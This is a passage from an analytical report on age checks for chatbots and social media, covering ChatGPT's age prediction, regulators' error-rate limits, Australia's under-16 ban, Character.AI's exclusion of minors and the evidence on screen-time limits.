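The software was less accurate for older adults, people who were not white and, near the thresholds, people who looked female. Errors among older adults rarely matter for a limit of 18, because a 70-year-old whose age the software estimates as 60 still passes. The developers also had too few photos of Indigenous Australians to train on, so a low average error across the whole sample gives little assurance that the software is accurate for them.

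### OpenAI's age prediction

In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT, which estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the person talks about.

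ChatGPT switches to a teenage version when the system estimates that a user is probably a minor, when the estimate is uncertain, or when there is too little information. Since August 2026 OpenAI has called this version ChatGPT for Teens, and people who give their age as 13 to 17 also get it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. It reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play and the promotion of unhealthy dieting, but users can still hold ordinary conversations.

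Defaulting to the teenage version of ChatGPT when a user's age is uncertain protects teenagers but restricts some adults. Adults who have new accounts or use ChatGPT only occasionally give the system little data, so they are presumably more likely to be placed in the teenage version. Predictions can also change, so someone who has used the adult version for months may suddenly lose it.

An adult can appeal through Persona, an identity-verification company, with a live selfie or a government document, depending on the country. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. The selfie check also only estimates age, so a 19-year-old who looks 16 could fail it too and need a document. Once Persona confirms that a user is an adult, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. This spares adults from repeated checks, but if the selfie check wrongly passes a 16-year-old, their later behaviour won't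 trigger another prediction.

The only reported error rate comes from a Wall Street Journal article about OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI's age check mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, and ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million would get the adult version. OpenAI has since postponed the feature indefinitely and says it is still refining the age check, so the current rate may be lower.

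There is no matching figure for adults wrongly classed as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults frustrated that ChatGPT had placed them in the teenage version, but complaints can't show how common the problem is. Without that figure it is hard to tell whether 12% is a good result, because a system could avoid wrongly passing any minors by treating every user as a minor.

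### What error rates do regulators accept?

Some regulators now set maximum error rates for age checks by social media companies, but not yet for chatbots. New York's attorney general released final rules under the SAFE for Kids Act, a law on addictive feeds, in July 2026, and they take effect on January 25, 2027 (Inside Privacy, *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, 2026). Meta accepted similar limits for Facebook and Instagram in a 2026 settlement with most of the country's attorneys general. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) compares the rules with the settlement, and EFF (2026) quotes the settlement's clauses.

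The table shows the largest share of minors that a method may wrongly pass. Meta's limits are looser for methods that it develops itself.

| User's age | New York | Meta, commercial methods | Meta, own methods, first year | Meta, own methods, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 15% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| 16 | 8% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| 14–15 | 2% | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| 13 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 5% |

For a service with equal numbers of users at each age from 13 to 17, New York's limits allow an average error rate of 5.6% ((1 + 2 + 2 + 8 + 15) ÷ 5). Meta's limits allow 5.8% for commercial methods and 9.8% for its own in the first year. OpenAI's reported 12% is higher than all three. At that rate, OpenAI could meet New York's limits only if more than half of ChatGPT's minors were 17.

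The rules also count errors differently. New York counts inconclusive checks as errors, whereas the Meta settlement excludes cases in which a user tricked the age check. A company could therefore meet the settlement's limits even if many more minors were using adult accounts than the table suggests.

EFF points out that the settlement sets no limit on how many adults Meta may wrongly restrict. Meta only has to offer them a clear way to appeal, decide appeals promptly and explain the result. If a company can break the rules by passing too many minors but not by restricting too many adults, it has a reason to make its checks stricter than necessary. Adults who are wrongly restricted then stay restricted if they don't appeal or can't prove their age.

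### A check on one million users

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10% are minors. Its age check misses 10% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

| | Treated as minors | Treated as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

The check wrongly passes 10,000 minors and wrongly restricts 45,000 adults. It is right about 95% of adults, yet one in three of the users it flags is an adult. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a 5% error rate among adults produces many wrongly flagged users.

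The same check would flag a very different mix of adults and minors on another service. If only 2% of users were minors, it would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three-quarters of the people it restricted would be adults. If 30% were minors, that share would be about 11%. An error rate from one product therefore doesn't show how many adults a check will inconvenience on another.

Overall accuracy can be even more misleading. The check in the example correctly classifies 945,000 of the million users, or 94.5%. A laxer check that wrongly passed 40% of minors but flagged only 1% of adults would be 95.1% accurate. Utah's SB 194, a social media law that a court has blocked, would require 95% accuracy, Zweifel-Keegan reports. If that meant the share of all users classified correctly, the lax check would meet the requirement but the better one would not.

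Appeals reduce the number of restricted adults but can also let more minors through. If 80% of the 45,000 restricted adults appealed successfully, 9,000 would remain in the version for minors. If half of the 90,000 correctly flagged minors also appealed with a selfie, and the selfie check wrongly passed 10% of them, another 4,500 minors would get the adult version, bringing the total to 14,500. An operator that reports only the accuracy of its first check would leave out those additional 4,500 minors.

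How much each mistake matters depends on what the operator does with the result. If ChatGPT misclassifies an adult as a minor, the adult loses access to some kinds of content until an appeal succeeds. Character.AI excludes minors, so the same mistake there cuts the adult off completely. An operator that excludes minors therefore has more reason to avoid misclassifying adults, but a minor whom its check misses gets a product with no protections for teenagers.

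### The cost to privacy

OpenAI has called its age checks a "privacy compromise for adults" that it considers worthwhile, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. The loss of privacy depends on the method. A document check can reveal a name, a birth date, a face and often an address. Facial estimation needs only the face, and most companies in the Australian trial processed the image temporarily or on the user's device without keeping it.

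Age inference requires no new information from the user, but it uses private behaviour for a purpose the user may not expect. Conversations with a companion chatbot may cover illness, sex or family trouble. Where the option is available, OpenAI lets users who object verify their age instead by giving a selfie or document to another company, Persona. An adult who wants the full version of ChatGPT must therefore accept either that check or an analysis of how they use it.

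Identity documents do the most damage if they leak, because a thief can use them for fraud and the owner can't change a face or a birth date. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government identification. A contractor had used the photos to review age-related appeals, so the people at risk included adults who had submitted documents because an age check misjudged their age.

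Deleting documents quickly limits what an attacker can take. Persona deletes OpenAI users' selfies and documents within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Suppose the 45,000 wrongly restricted adults in the example each uploaded one document, spread evenly over a year. With deletion after seven days, a thief who broke in would find about 860 documents, compared with 45,000 at the end of the year if the company kept them all. An intruder who went unnoticed for months could still copy each document as it arrived.

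Deletion rules also have exceptions. Under the settlement, Meta must queue age-check data for deletion once it has determined a user's age, and then delete it "in a reasonable period of time", which the settlement doesn't define. Meta can keep some data about the method a user went through for as long as it needs that data to detect cheating, and then has 90 days to delete it. These limits don't cover the result of the check or the user's stated birth date. New York's S9051B, which does cover chatbots, is stricter and generally requires immediate deletion.

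Anonymous proofs of age could remove much of the remaining risk. France already uses a "double-blind" system for pornography sites, but the United States has nothing comparable, according to Citizen Digital's *Meta's teen safety deal runs into an unsolved problem*. In the French system, a third party checks the user's age without knowing which site requested the check, and the site receives only a pass or fail result.

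Cryptography can achieve something similar without a third party taking part in every visit:

1. A trusted body, such as a government office, checks a person's document once and puts a signed digital credential on their phone.
2. A chatbot operator asks whether the person is at least 18.
3. The phone produces a mathematical proof that the birth date in the credential is early enough, without revealing the date or the person's name.
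4. The operator checks that the proof is valid and stores only the answer.

This largely answers the objection that each chatbot company would build up its own store of passports. But someone still has to check a document at the start, so it doesn't help adults who have none. Facial estimation can't replace that check, because the Age Check Certification Scheme considers an estimated age too uncertain to be the basis for a digital credential.

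An anonymous proof of age would not make a companion chatbot anonymous. Many users sign in with an email address or pay by card, and they may tell the chatbot their names, where they work and what worries them. The proof would keep users' identity documents from the operator, but the operator would still have their conversations, which are often more sensitive.

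## Do age gates keep minors out in practice?

The best-studied age gate has kept few minors out. Australia set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts in December 2025. In a survey three months later, four in five children aged 10 to 15 were still using the restricted platforms. Among those who still had an account, half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

Laboratory error rates are a best case for any age gate, because the people in NIST's photos weren't trying to get past one. A 15-year-old who wants an account may get several attempts. eSafety, the Australian regulator, reports in *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) that some platforms let under-16s repeat the same check until they passed. If a check wrongly passes 10% of 15-year-olds and each attempt is independent, 41% will pass within five attempts. Repeated estimates of the same face aren't independent,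 so the true figure would be lower, but still above 10%.

An age check also works only on people who take it. If half of all minors never take one, that half can still use the chatbots, even if the software makes no errors.

### Australia's minimum age of 16

The Australian law took effect on December 10, 2025. Platforms must take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts, and the regulator, eSafety, has focused on ten platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalties. The law covers only accounts, so a 12-year-old can still lawfully watch YouTube without signing in.

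By mid-December platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, and by early March they had blocked more than 300,000 others. eSafety warns that the count doesn't show how many users lost access. A research protocol, *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, estimates that the removals would affect about 1,194,000 young people, or nearly four accounts each. A child who lost three of four accounts would add three to the total and still be on social media. Some of the accounts were idle. Others were with companies that use one login for several services, so the count can include a child who had never used the restricted service.

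Surveys of children come closer to measuring that. *Early days, early insights* (2026), from the regulator eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026. Of every 100 children, 52 had an account on a restricted platform before the law. Three months later, 37 of them still had one, 13 did not, and the others gave no clear answer. Ten of those 13 still used the platforms without an account. Only three had stopped, or about 6% of the original account holders, although a third of account holders said a platform had shut down one of their accounts. Another five children in every 100 had an account they hadn't had before.

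Other surveys found much the same. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents independently of the regulator. *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (AdNews, 2026) summarises a survey that the research company Pureprofile published in June.

| Survey | Who | Under-16s using restricted platforms | Under-16s with an account |
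|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety, January–February 2026 | 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 | – | 31% (50% before the law) |
| eSafety, March–April 2026 | 803 children aged 10 to 15 | 82% (86% before) | 42% (52% before) |
| Barnes and colleagues, about three months after the law | 408 adolescents aged 12 to 16 | Over 85% | 54–68%, depending on age |
| Pureprofile, published June 2026 | Under-16s | 78% | – |

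Parents reported the fewest accounts. Their survey included 8- and 9-year-olds, who are less likely to have accounts, but parents may also not know about every account. In the survey of children, the share of social media users whose parents were unaware of their use rose from 23% to 33%. eSafety found this rise only among the parents of girls and of 10- to 12-year-olds. Some parents may have assumed that the law had kept their children off social media, and some children may have stopped mentioning their use. Parents who don't know that their child uses a platform are less likely to notice if the child runs into trouble there.

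### Evasion or inaction?

eSafety asked the children who still had accounts why they had them, and they could give several reasons. Besides the 50% whom a platform hadn't asked to confirm their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said that the age check had got their age wrong. Deliberate evasion of a check was less common. About 12% had fooled one, 11% had a parent's help in getting round it, and 9% had opened a new account after losing the old one. These figures probably understate how many children would evade a stricter gate, since most had no need to try.

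In Pureprofile's survey, only 31% of the children had ever faced a face scan, and close to half of those said it had let them pass as older than 16. This suggests that many children might still get through if more of them were checked. Children may exaggerate such successes, but many of those who said this were presumably 14 or 15, the ages at which facial estimation is least able to enforce a limit of 16.

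The platforms have so far paid no penalty. In March 2026 eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and it hoped to decide on enforcement by the middle of the year. Before a platform can be fined, eSafety has to prove in court that it failed to take reasonable steps, according to the regulator's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*. A bill in June proposed doubling the maximum fine to A$99 million and letting the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*. By August 19 eSafety had not begun penalty proceedings, MLex (2026) reported. In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said that the regulator was using its new powers to prepare a Federal Court case against the five platforms. The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over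 under-16 social media ban* (2026), which reported her statement, puts the maximum penalty at A$109.2 million.

Australia's results therefore come from age checks that platforms had only partly put in place. The public health researcher Amrit Kaur Purba, quoted in Psychiatric News, wrote that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one". A platform facing a nine-figure penalty might keep out more minors, but it would probably also wrongly restrict more people who are old enough.

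### Did use or wellbeing change?

Barnes and colleagues tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing adolescents just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups are alike in most ways, but the law applies only to the younger group. If the law worked, daily use and time spent should jump at the sixteenth birthday, but the researchers found no clear jump in either.

This is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. The team planned a sample large enough to detect a huge effect, with 90% of adolescents on one side of the birthday using social media daily and 45% on the other. They could easily have missed a fall of 10 or 15 percentage points. The method also measures the effect at the age where age checks are least reliable, so a gate could fail there and still stop 12-year-olds.

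But the simpler comparison over time doesn't suggest that it stopped them. Daily use stayed about the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. However, the groups were small, and BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, notes that the participants came mostly from one state and reported their own use.

eSafety found no change in children's sleep quality, self-esteem, psychological distress or wellbeing. With so little change in use, there was hardly anything for wellbeing to respond to. About 65% of the children said that the law had had no impact on them, 20% reported a negative impact and 12% a positive one. Before it started, 44% had expected a negative impact. The British campaign group Molly Rose Foundation (2026) cites a press report that one in ten people seeking help from headspace, an Australian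 youth mental health service, raised the ban as an issue. That shows distress about the law among young people who were already struggling, but not how many felt worse overall.

Better evidence should follow. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that will survey young adolescents four times, and eSafety's evaluation runs until late 2027. Even a well-enforced gate may produce only a small average improvement. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that broad reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health.

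### Britain's checks on pornography sites

Traffic to pornography sites in Britain is evidence of what visitors do when some sites check ages and others don't. Since July 25, 2025, the Online Safety Act has required sites that carry pornography to use strong age checks. Pornhub introduced checks, and its British visits fell by 47% over roughly the next two weeks, according to Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic. That August, The Washington Post examined 90 of the most popular pornography sites in Britain and found that 14 had no checks and that traffic had risen at all 14.

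The fall in Pornhub's traffic doesn't measure how many minors the checks stopped. Most of its visitors were presumably adults, and many adults would rather leave than show their face or passport. Some visitors may also have reached the site in ways that British traffic figures miss. The rise at the other sites is good evidence that people switched, but nobody knows their ages. It also shows that a site could gain visitors by ignoring the law, at least until the regulator acted. In December 2025 Ofcom fined AVS Group, which ran 18 pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks.

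A companion chatbot could gain in the same way, because users can switch to a rival's website as easily as to another pornography site. In June 2026 the British government announced that it would ban social media for under-16s and set a minimum age of 18 for chatbots that simulate romance or sex. Madeline Reinecke, an Oxford researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK Government announcing a ban on social media*, called the chatbot rule reasonable but narrow. The adolescents in her research saw AI romance as an unlikely but potentially harmful risk.

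### Character.AI shuts out minors

Character.AI has gone further than any of these laws requires. On October 29, 2025, it announced that by November 25 it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Until then it had accepted users as young as 13 in the United States. The company cited concern about how such conversations might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). That concern would apply to gradual harms such as dependence.

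The company phased out chat for minors. Deccan Herald reports that it first limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. Afterwards, they could still use other parts of the app, including Stories. Synnistry's *Character AI Bans Open Chats for Teen Users* explains that a teenager using Stories picks some characters and a genre, writes or generates a short premise, and then chooses between set options to decide what happens next. Teenagers can still create fiction this way, but they have little room to confide in a character about something like a bad day at school.

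Character.AI's age gate depends on knowing who is under 18, and the company had relied on the date of birth that users entered. In a guide written while the company was preparing the ban, Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users could easily enter a false date. Character.AI said it would add its own age-estimation software and outside tools, including Persona, which handles OpenAI's appeals. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the process as soon as the company announced it.

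SiliconANGLE expected about 10% of the app's 20 million users, or two million people, to leave. That estimate can cover only the minors the company knows about. A 15-year-old who had always claimed to be 20 would count as an adult unless the new software detected the false age. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of these checks since the ban took effect, or a study that followed the users who left, so the clearest natural experiment on companion chatbots and minors has produced almost no data.

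The Wall Street Journal described teenagers saying tearful goodbyes to their Character.AI characters in November 2025. Their loss differs from that of a child who loses Instagram, who may still be able to reach the same friends elsewhere. One parent told eSafety that her daughter had swapped phone numbers with her friends before the Australian law began and set up a WhatsApp group chat. A teenager attached to a Character.AI character can't take it to another app, though she may be able to build an imitation.

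### Does a gate send minors somewhere worse?

Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, acknowledged that some teenagers might move to other companies' chatbots, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. He hoped competitors would follow his example. If they don't, an effective age gate can still increase harm, because the minors it excludes may choose a service with weaker safeguards.

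The more minors an age gate sends to a rival chatbot, the smaller the difference in danger needed for the gate to do more harm than good. Suppose 1,000 minors use a chatbot that seriously harms 1% of them, or ten people, in a year. An age gate then turns away 600, of whom 300 give up chatbots and 300 switch to a rival. The other 400 pass as adults and stay. If their risk is unchanged, four of them are harmed. The gate does more harm than good only if more than six of the 300 who switched are harmed, which would make the rival more than twice as dangerous. If 540 of the 600 switched, the rival would need to be only about 11% more dangerous.

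The minors who stay may also face more risk, because they now have adult accounts. If their risk rose from 1% to 1.5%, six of the 400 would come to harm instead of four. With 300 switching to a rival, the benefit would then disappear if the rival were one-third more dangerous.

Nobody has measured these quantities for chatbots, and Australia's evidence on switching is mixed. In eSafety's survey, the share of children using messaging platforms at least daily rose from 41% to 52%. More children used Pinterest and BeReal, which were not on eSafety's list of restricted platforms, and Pureprofile reported moves to Discord and YouTube Kids. But the rise in messaging appeared only among girls, who were using social media as often as before, so messaging doesn't seem to have replaced it. The first survey also took place around the end of the Australian school year, when children's habits change anyway.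 Messaging a friend may well be better for a child than scrolling through strangers' videos.

Children did not report using AI chatbots more often after the law took effect. This is weak evidence against the fear that banning social media drives children to AI companions, because few of them had left social media. It also doesn't show what people do after losing access to a chatbot.

The app a teenager moves to matters as much as whether she leaves the first one. A teenager who leaves Character.AI for ChatGPT's teenage version is probably safer than one who moves to a small romantic app with no crisis protocol. An age gate at a single company is riskier than the same gate across a whole market because it leaves many such apps open to her.

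Supporters of age gates reply that a gate needn't stop everyone. A determined 16-year-old will find a way in, but an extra step may put off a curious 10-year-old or someone who would have used the app only twice. Some evidence supports focusing on the youngest children. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health*, reports University of New South Wales research suggesting that the age at which children start using social media may matter as much as restricting access. But parents who let their children start later may differ in other ways, so the delay itself may not be what helps.

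Evidence from Australia doesn't yet confirm this reply. Barnes and colleagues found that daily use fell among 14- and 15-year-olds but did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds. However, surveys taken three months into a law mostly cover children who already had the habit. The effect on a child who was eight when the law began, and who never opens an account, would take years to appear.

Friction may also reduce use by easing peer pressure. The share of Australian children who thought that most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, and fewer felt that those without it were missing out. One child told eSafety that the law "took the pressure off having what everyone else has". This effect would probably be weaker for companion chatbots, because a chatbot is just as useful to a teenager whose friends have all given it up. Switching to another chatbot is also easier than switching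 social networks, because her friends don't have to move with her. Her reasons to stay with one chatbot are the character and its memory of her, and she loses both when an age gate shuts her out.

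## Have time limits on social media and games reduced use or harm?

Time limits have reduced use most when people chose them or agreed to try them, and least when a government or platform applied them to everyone. South Korea's night-time gaming ban cut young adolescents' internet use by less than four minutes a day, and TikTok's default limit for teenagers cut their time on the app by a minute and a half. Adults who could set their own limits spent about 22 minutes less a day on social media and similar apps. Any gains in wellbeing found in trials have mostly been small, and nearly all the participants were students or older adults.

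### China's limits on gaming

China has the strictest rules. From November 2019, game companies had to stop under-18s from playing for more than an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays, and from playing at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government restricted play to between 8 and 9 p.m. only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, which cut the legal maximum in an ordinary week from ten and a half hours to three.

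Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, analysed play records from the 11 weeks before and after China's 2019 playtime rules began. The records covered 2.4 billion player profiles and 7 billion hours of play, and came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. The share of profiles with heavy play rose slightly, from 0.77% in an average week to 0.88%, and average play rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. The researchers don't attribute the increase to the rules, because heavy play grew even more in countries such as Belgium and Sweden. They also found no fall in heavy play after the 2021 rules.

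However, the records don't include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of play time on its games in September 2020. If minors accounted for the same share of heavy play in the Unity data and the law had stopped all of it, the overall rate would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%. Ordinary changes in adults' play could easily hide a drop that small. The researchers had also decided in advance to treat only a twofold change in the odds of heavy play as meaningful, which a law for minors could hardly have produced. They think the most likely explanation is that the law didn't work, but their data are also compatible with a law that worked on minors.

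Tencent's own figures are much more favourable to the law. The company said minors' share of play time had dropped to 0.7% by September 2021. But it could count only the minors it recognised. A 14-year-old who borrowed his grandmother's account, a known loophole, would be counted as an adult. He could also switch to games from small developers, who may find it harder to check ages and whose games probably make up most of the Unity data. Recorded play by minors clearly fell at Tencent, but nobody outside the industry has measured how much less minors actually played.

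### South Korea's night-time ban

From November 2011, South Korea barred companies from offering online computer games to under-16s between midnight and 6 a.m. The government wanted adolescents to sleep more and hoped to prevent internet addiction.

*Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used a national survey of about 244,000 adolescents from 2011 to 2015. It compared changes among those aged 15 or under with changes among older adolescents, whom the shutdown law didn't cover. This comparison removes the effect of any trend that influenced both groups equally, as the spread of smartphones may have.

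In 2012 the younger group's internet use fell by 3.6 minutes a day relative to the older group's. The difference was 3.2 minutes in 2013 and indistinguishable from zero by 2014. The initial fall was larger and lasted longer among girls, adolescents with low grades and those who exercised little. The researchers found no effect on sleep or internet addiction in any group large enough to change the average.

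A small average effect can include a larger effect on a few people. If one adolescent in 17 gave up an hour of play each night and the rest changed nothing, the average would also fall by about 3.6 minutes. In that case, the ban might have helped those few, though the benefit would have faded within three years. The ban also covered computer games while adolescents were moving to their phones.

Alongside its compulsory ban, South Korea had an optional system that let families choose which hours to block. *A Study on the effect of the policy of online game shutdown* (2014) found that neither system affected how long young people played. Bahk reports in *Korea to lift game curfew for children* that the government decided to abolish the compulsory ban because it saw no positive effect and considered the law outdated. The repeal took effect in January 2022 and left only the optional system, according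 to ungovr's *South Korea*, a legal reference page. The country therefore kept the measure that families were more likely to accept, without much evidence that it worked better.

### TikTok's 60-minute default

In 2023 TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18. A teenager who reaches it can enter a passcode and keep using the app, so it works more like a break reminder than a session limit.

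When TikTok tested the feature, teenagers' average time on the app fell by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents from a lawsuit by Kentucky, reported in OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). That average was still 47 minutes over the limit. The company's measures of success included "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage" but not reducing time on the app. The complaint alleges that TikTok planned to reconsider the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*.

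Other states have made similar accusations. North Carolina's complaint (North Carolina Department of Justice, 2024) lists the 60-minute limit among safety features that it says don't work as TikTok describes. TikTok has accused the states of quoting outdated documents out of context. Context could change what the documents show about the company's motives, but not the size of the fall, which was a minute and a half.

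### Limits that people set themselves

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave about 2,000 American adults an app that recorded their phone use. Some could also use it to set a daily limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so people couldn't dismiss it while scrolling.

Over 12 weeks, people with the option to set limits spent 22 minutes (16%) less a day on social media, video and web browsing. Most chose to set limits, which suggests that many people want to use their phones less and welcome help with it. The group with this option also scored lower on a measure of phone addiction, though their general wellbeing changed little. The researchers paid another group to cut down for three weeks, and its members continued to use their phones less after the payments stopped. A temporary limit might therefore weaken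 a habit, at least for a while.

*Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, a more recent trial, tested Wellspent, an app that participants could adjust to their own needs. Over two weeks, they spent about 29 minutes less a day on the app they found most troublesome, but they reported no improvement in problematic social media use or in confidence that they could control their use. The researchers suggest that two weeks may be too short for those to change. It may also be that people need the tool to keep their use down.

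### Limits that researchers assigned

The best-known trial of a daily cap is *No More FOMO* (2018), by Melissa Hunt and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. They asked some of 143 students to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each per day for three weeks, while the others used them as usual. Students with the cap ended less lonely and less depressed than the others, and those who started with more symptoms of depression improved most.

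Anxiety and fear of missing out fell among students with a cap and among those without one. Both groups had to send in records of their phone use, which may have made them think more carefully about it. They may also have reported feeling better because they expected to.

*Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* (2025) describes a similar trial with 220 young people who were already distressed. Those who cut down became less depressed and anxious than those who didn't. This trial is especially relevant to vulnerable users because most trials recruit people who are doing fairly well and have little room to improve.

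In *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, Collis and Eggers capped students' use of Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat at ten minutes a day and monitored it with software. The students used messaging apps more instead, and their wellbeing and academic success showed no significant change.

Some participants ignore their assigned limit. In *Social media reduction and friendship outcomes in youth*, only some of the people asked to cut down did so, so the researchers compared people by how much they had reduced their use. This shows how those who succeeded differed from those who didn't, but it gives up the main advantage of random assignment. For example, people with close friends nearby may find it easier to leave Instagram, which could make leaving it look good for friendships.

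Experiments on quitting a platform completely have been much larger. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and more than 90% complied. This freed about an hour a day, which participants spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations. A later experiment with Meta, which published its findings on emotional state in 2025, involved about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users. Roughly a quarter of them left the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and the rest left for only the first of those weeks. Emotional state improved more in the six-week groups than in the one-week groups, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Giving up a platform altogether therefore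 had tiny effects on average, and a cap on one platform would probably do less.

### Britain's pilot with teenagers

In May 2026 the British government tested three restrictions on social media in the homes of 13- to 17-year-olds. *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), a report for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes interviews with 309 families before the trial and 307 afterwards. One group limited each app to 15 minutes a day, another blocked the apps from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and a third removed them. A fourth group changed nothing. For a month, parents applied the restrictions to six platforms, including Snapchat, TikTok and Instagram.

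| Restriction | Families | Followed it fully | Made small changes | Did not follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes per app per day | 75 | 32 (43%) | 28 | 15 |
| No access from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. | 81 | 53 (65%) | 23 | 5 |
| Apps removed | 73 | 51 (70%) | 19 | 3 |

The daily cap was the hardest to follow, even though it allowed 15 minutes on each of the six platforms, or up to 90 minutes in total. It kept interrupting conversations, and each interruption gave the teenager a reason to ask for more time. Parents sometimes agreed and then forgot to switch the control back on. Some families misread the rule and allowed only 15 minutes for all the apps together. A curfew needed one decision a day, and a phone could enforce it automatically.

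British families in all three groups reported better sleep, most consistently in the curfew group, whereas South Korea's night ban had no measurable effect on sleep. The British curfew may have worked better because it started three hours earlier, covered phones and relied on parents. But the British families were reporting their own results from a measure they had agreed to try, and nobody monitored their devices.

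Teenagers who followed the rules often moved to another screen. They watched YouTube or television, played games or opened the same platforms on a laptop. One parent had expected removing the apps to reduce time on the phone, but said it "just transferred to other places". Other teenagers read, drew or went for walks. Removing the apps also cut some teenagers off from their friends, especially those who organised everything on Snapchat. One 16-year-old felt "chronically out of the loop".

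The pilot can't show which restriction works best, because the researchers assigned each family to the option that family felt most comfortable with. Families that chose to remove the apps were probably more determined than average, which could explain why they complied most. Some families also switched to another group's rules during the month. GCSE and A-level exams gave some teenagers an extra reason to cut down, and the half-term holiday made it harder for others.

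The pilot also did not test the looser cap that most families would have preferred. The UK government had announced a limit of one hour a day in *Children and parents to pilot social media bans, time limits and curfews*. Families who tried the 15-minute version often suggested between 30 minutes and two hours. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about a looser limit, such as two hours a day, which would interrupt fewer conversations but also save less time.

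### How big is the average effect?

*Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants. Cutting down or stopping social media use reduced depression symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations (plausible range 0.10 to 0.41), after adjustment for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

A standard deviation measures how spread out people's scores are. Suppose 1,000 young adults fill in a depression questionnaire and 200 of them score above the level at which a doctor would want to investigate further. If the scores follow a bell curve and everyone's score falls by 0.25 standard deviations, about 138 people remain above that level.

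| Effect | People above the level, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No change | 200 |
| 0.10 (low end of the range) | 173 |
| 0.25 (best estimate) | 138 |
| 0.41 (high end of the range) | 105 |

On the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, a standard deviation is often around five points, so a change of 0.25 standard deviations is a little over one point. Someone who went from sleeping badly on several days in a fortnight to sleeping well would improve by one point. Most people would hardly notice a change of this size, but 62 fewer people above the level in a group of 1,000 would be a good result for such an inexpensive measure.

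That result depends on people cutting down. TikTok's default limit reduced use by a minute and a half a day. If participants in the trials cut their use by an hour a day, and the benefit is proportional to the reduction, the limit's expected effect would be one-fortieth as large, or about 0.006 standard deviations. In the group of 1,000, fewer than two people would drop below the level.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

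Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials, have reached different conclusions about social media. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average effect that he couldn't distinguish from zero. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) covered 32 articles and 5,544 people and found a small improvement in wellbeing. May and colleagues' estimate of the effect on depression is among the more favourable.

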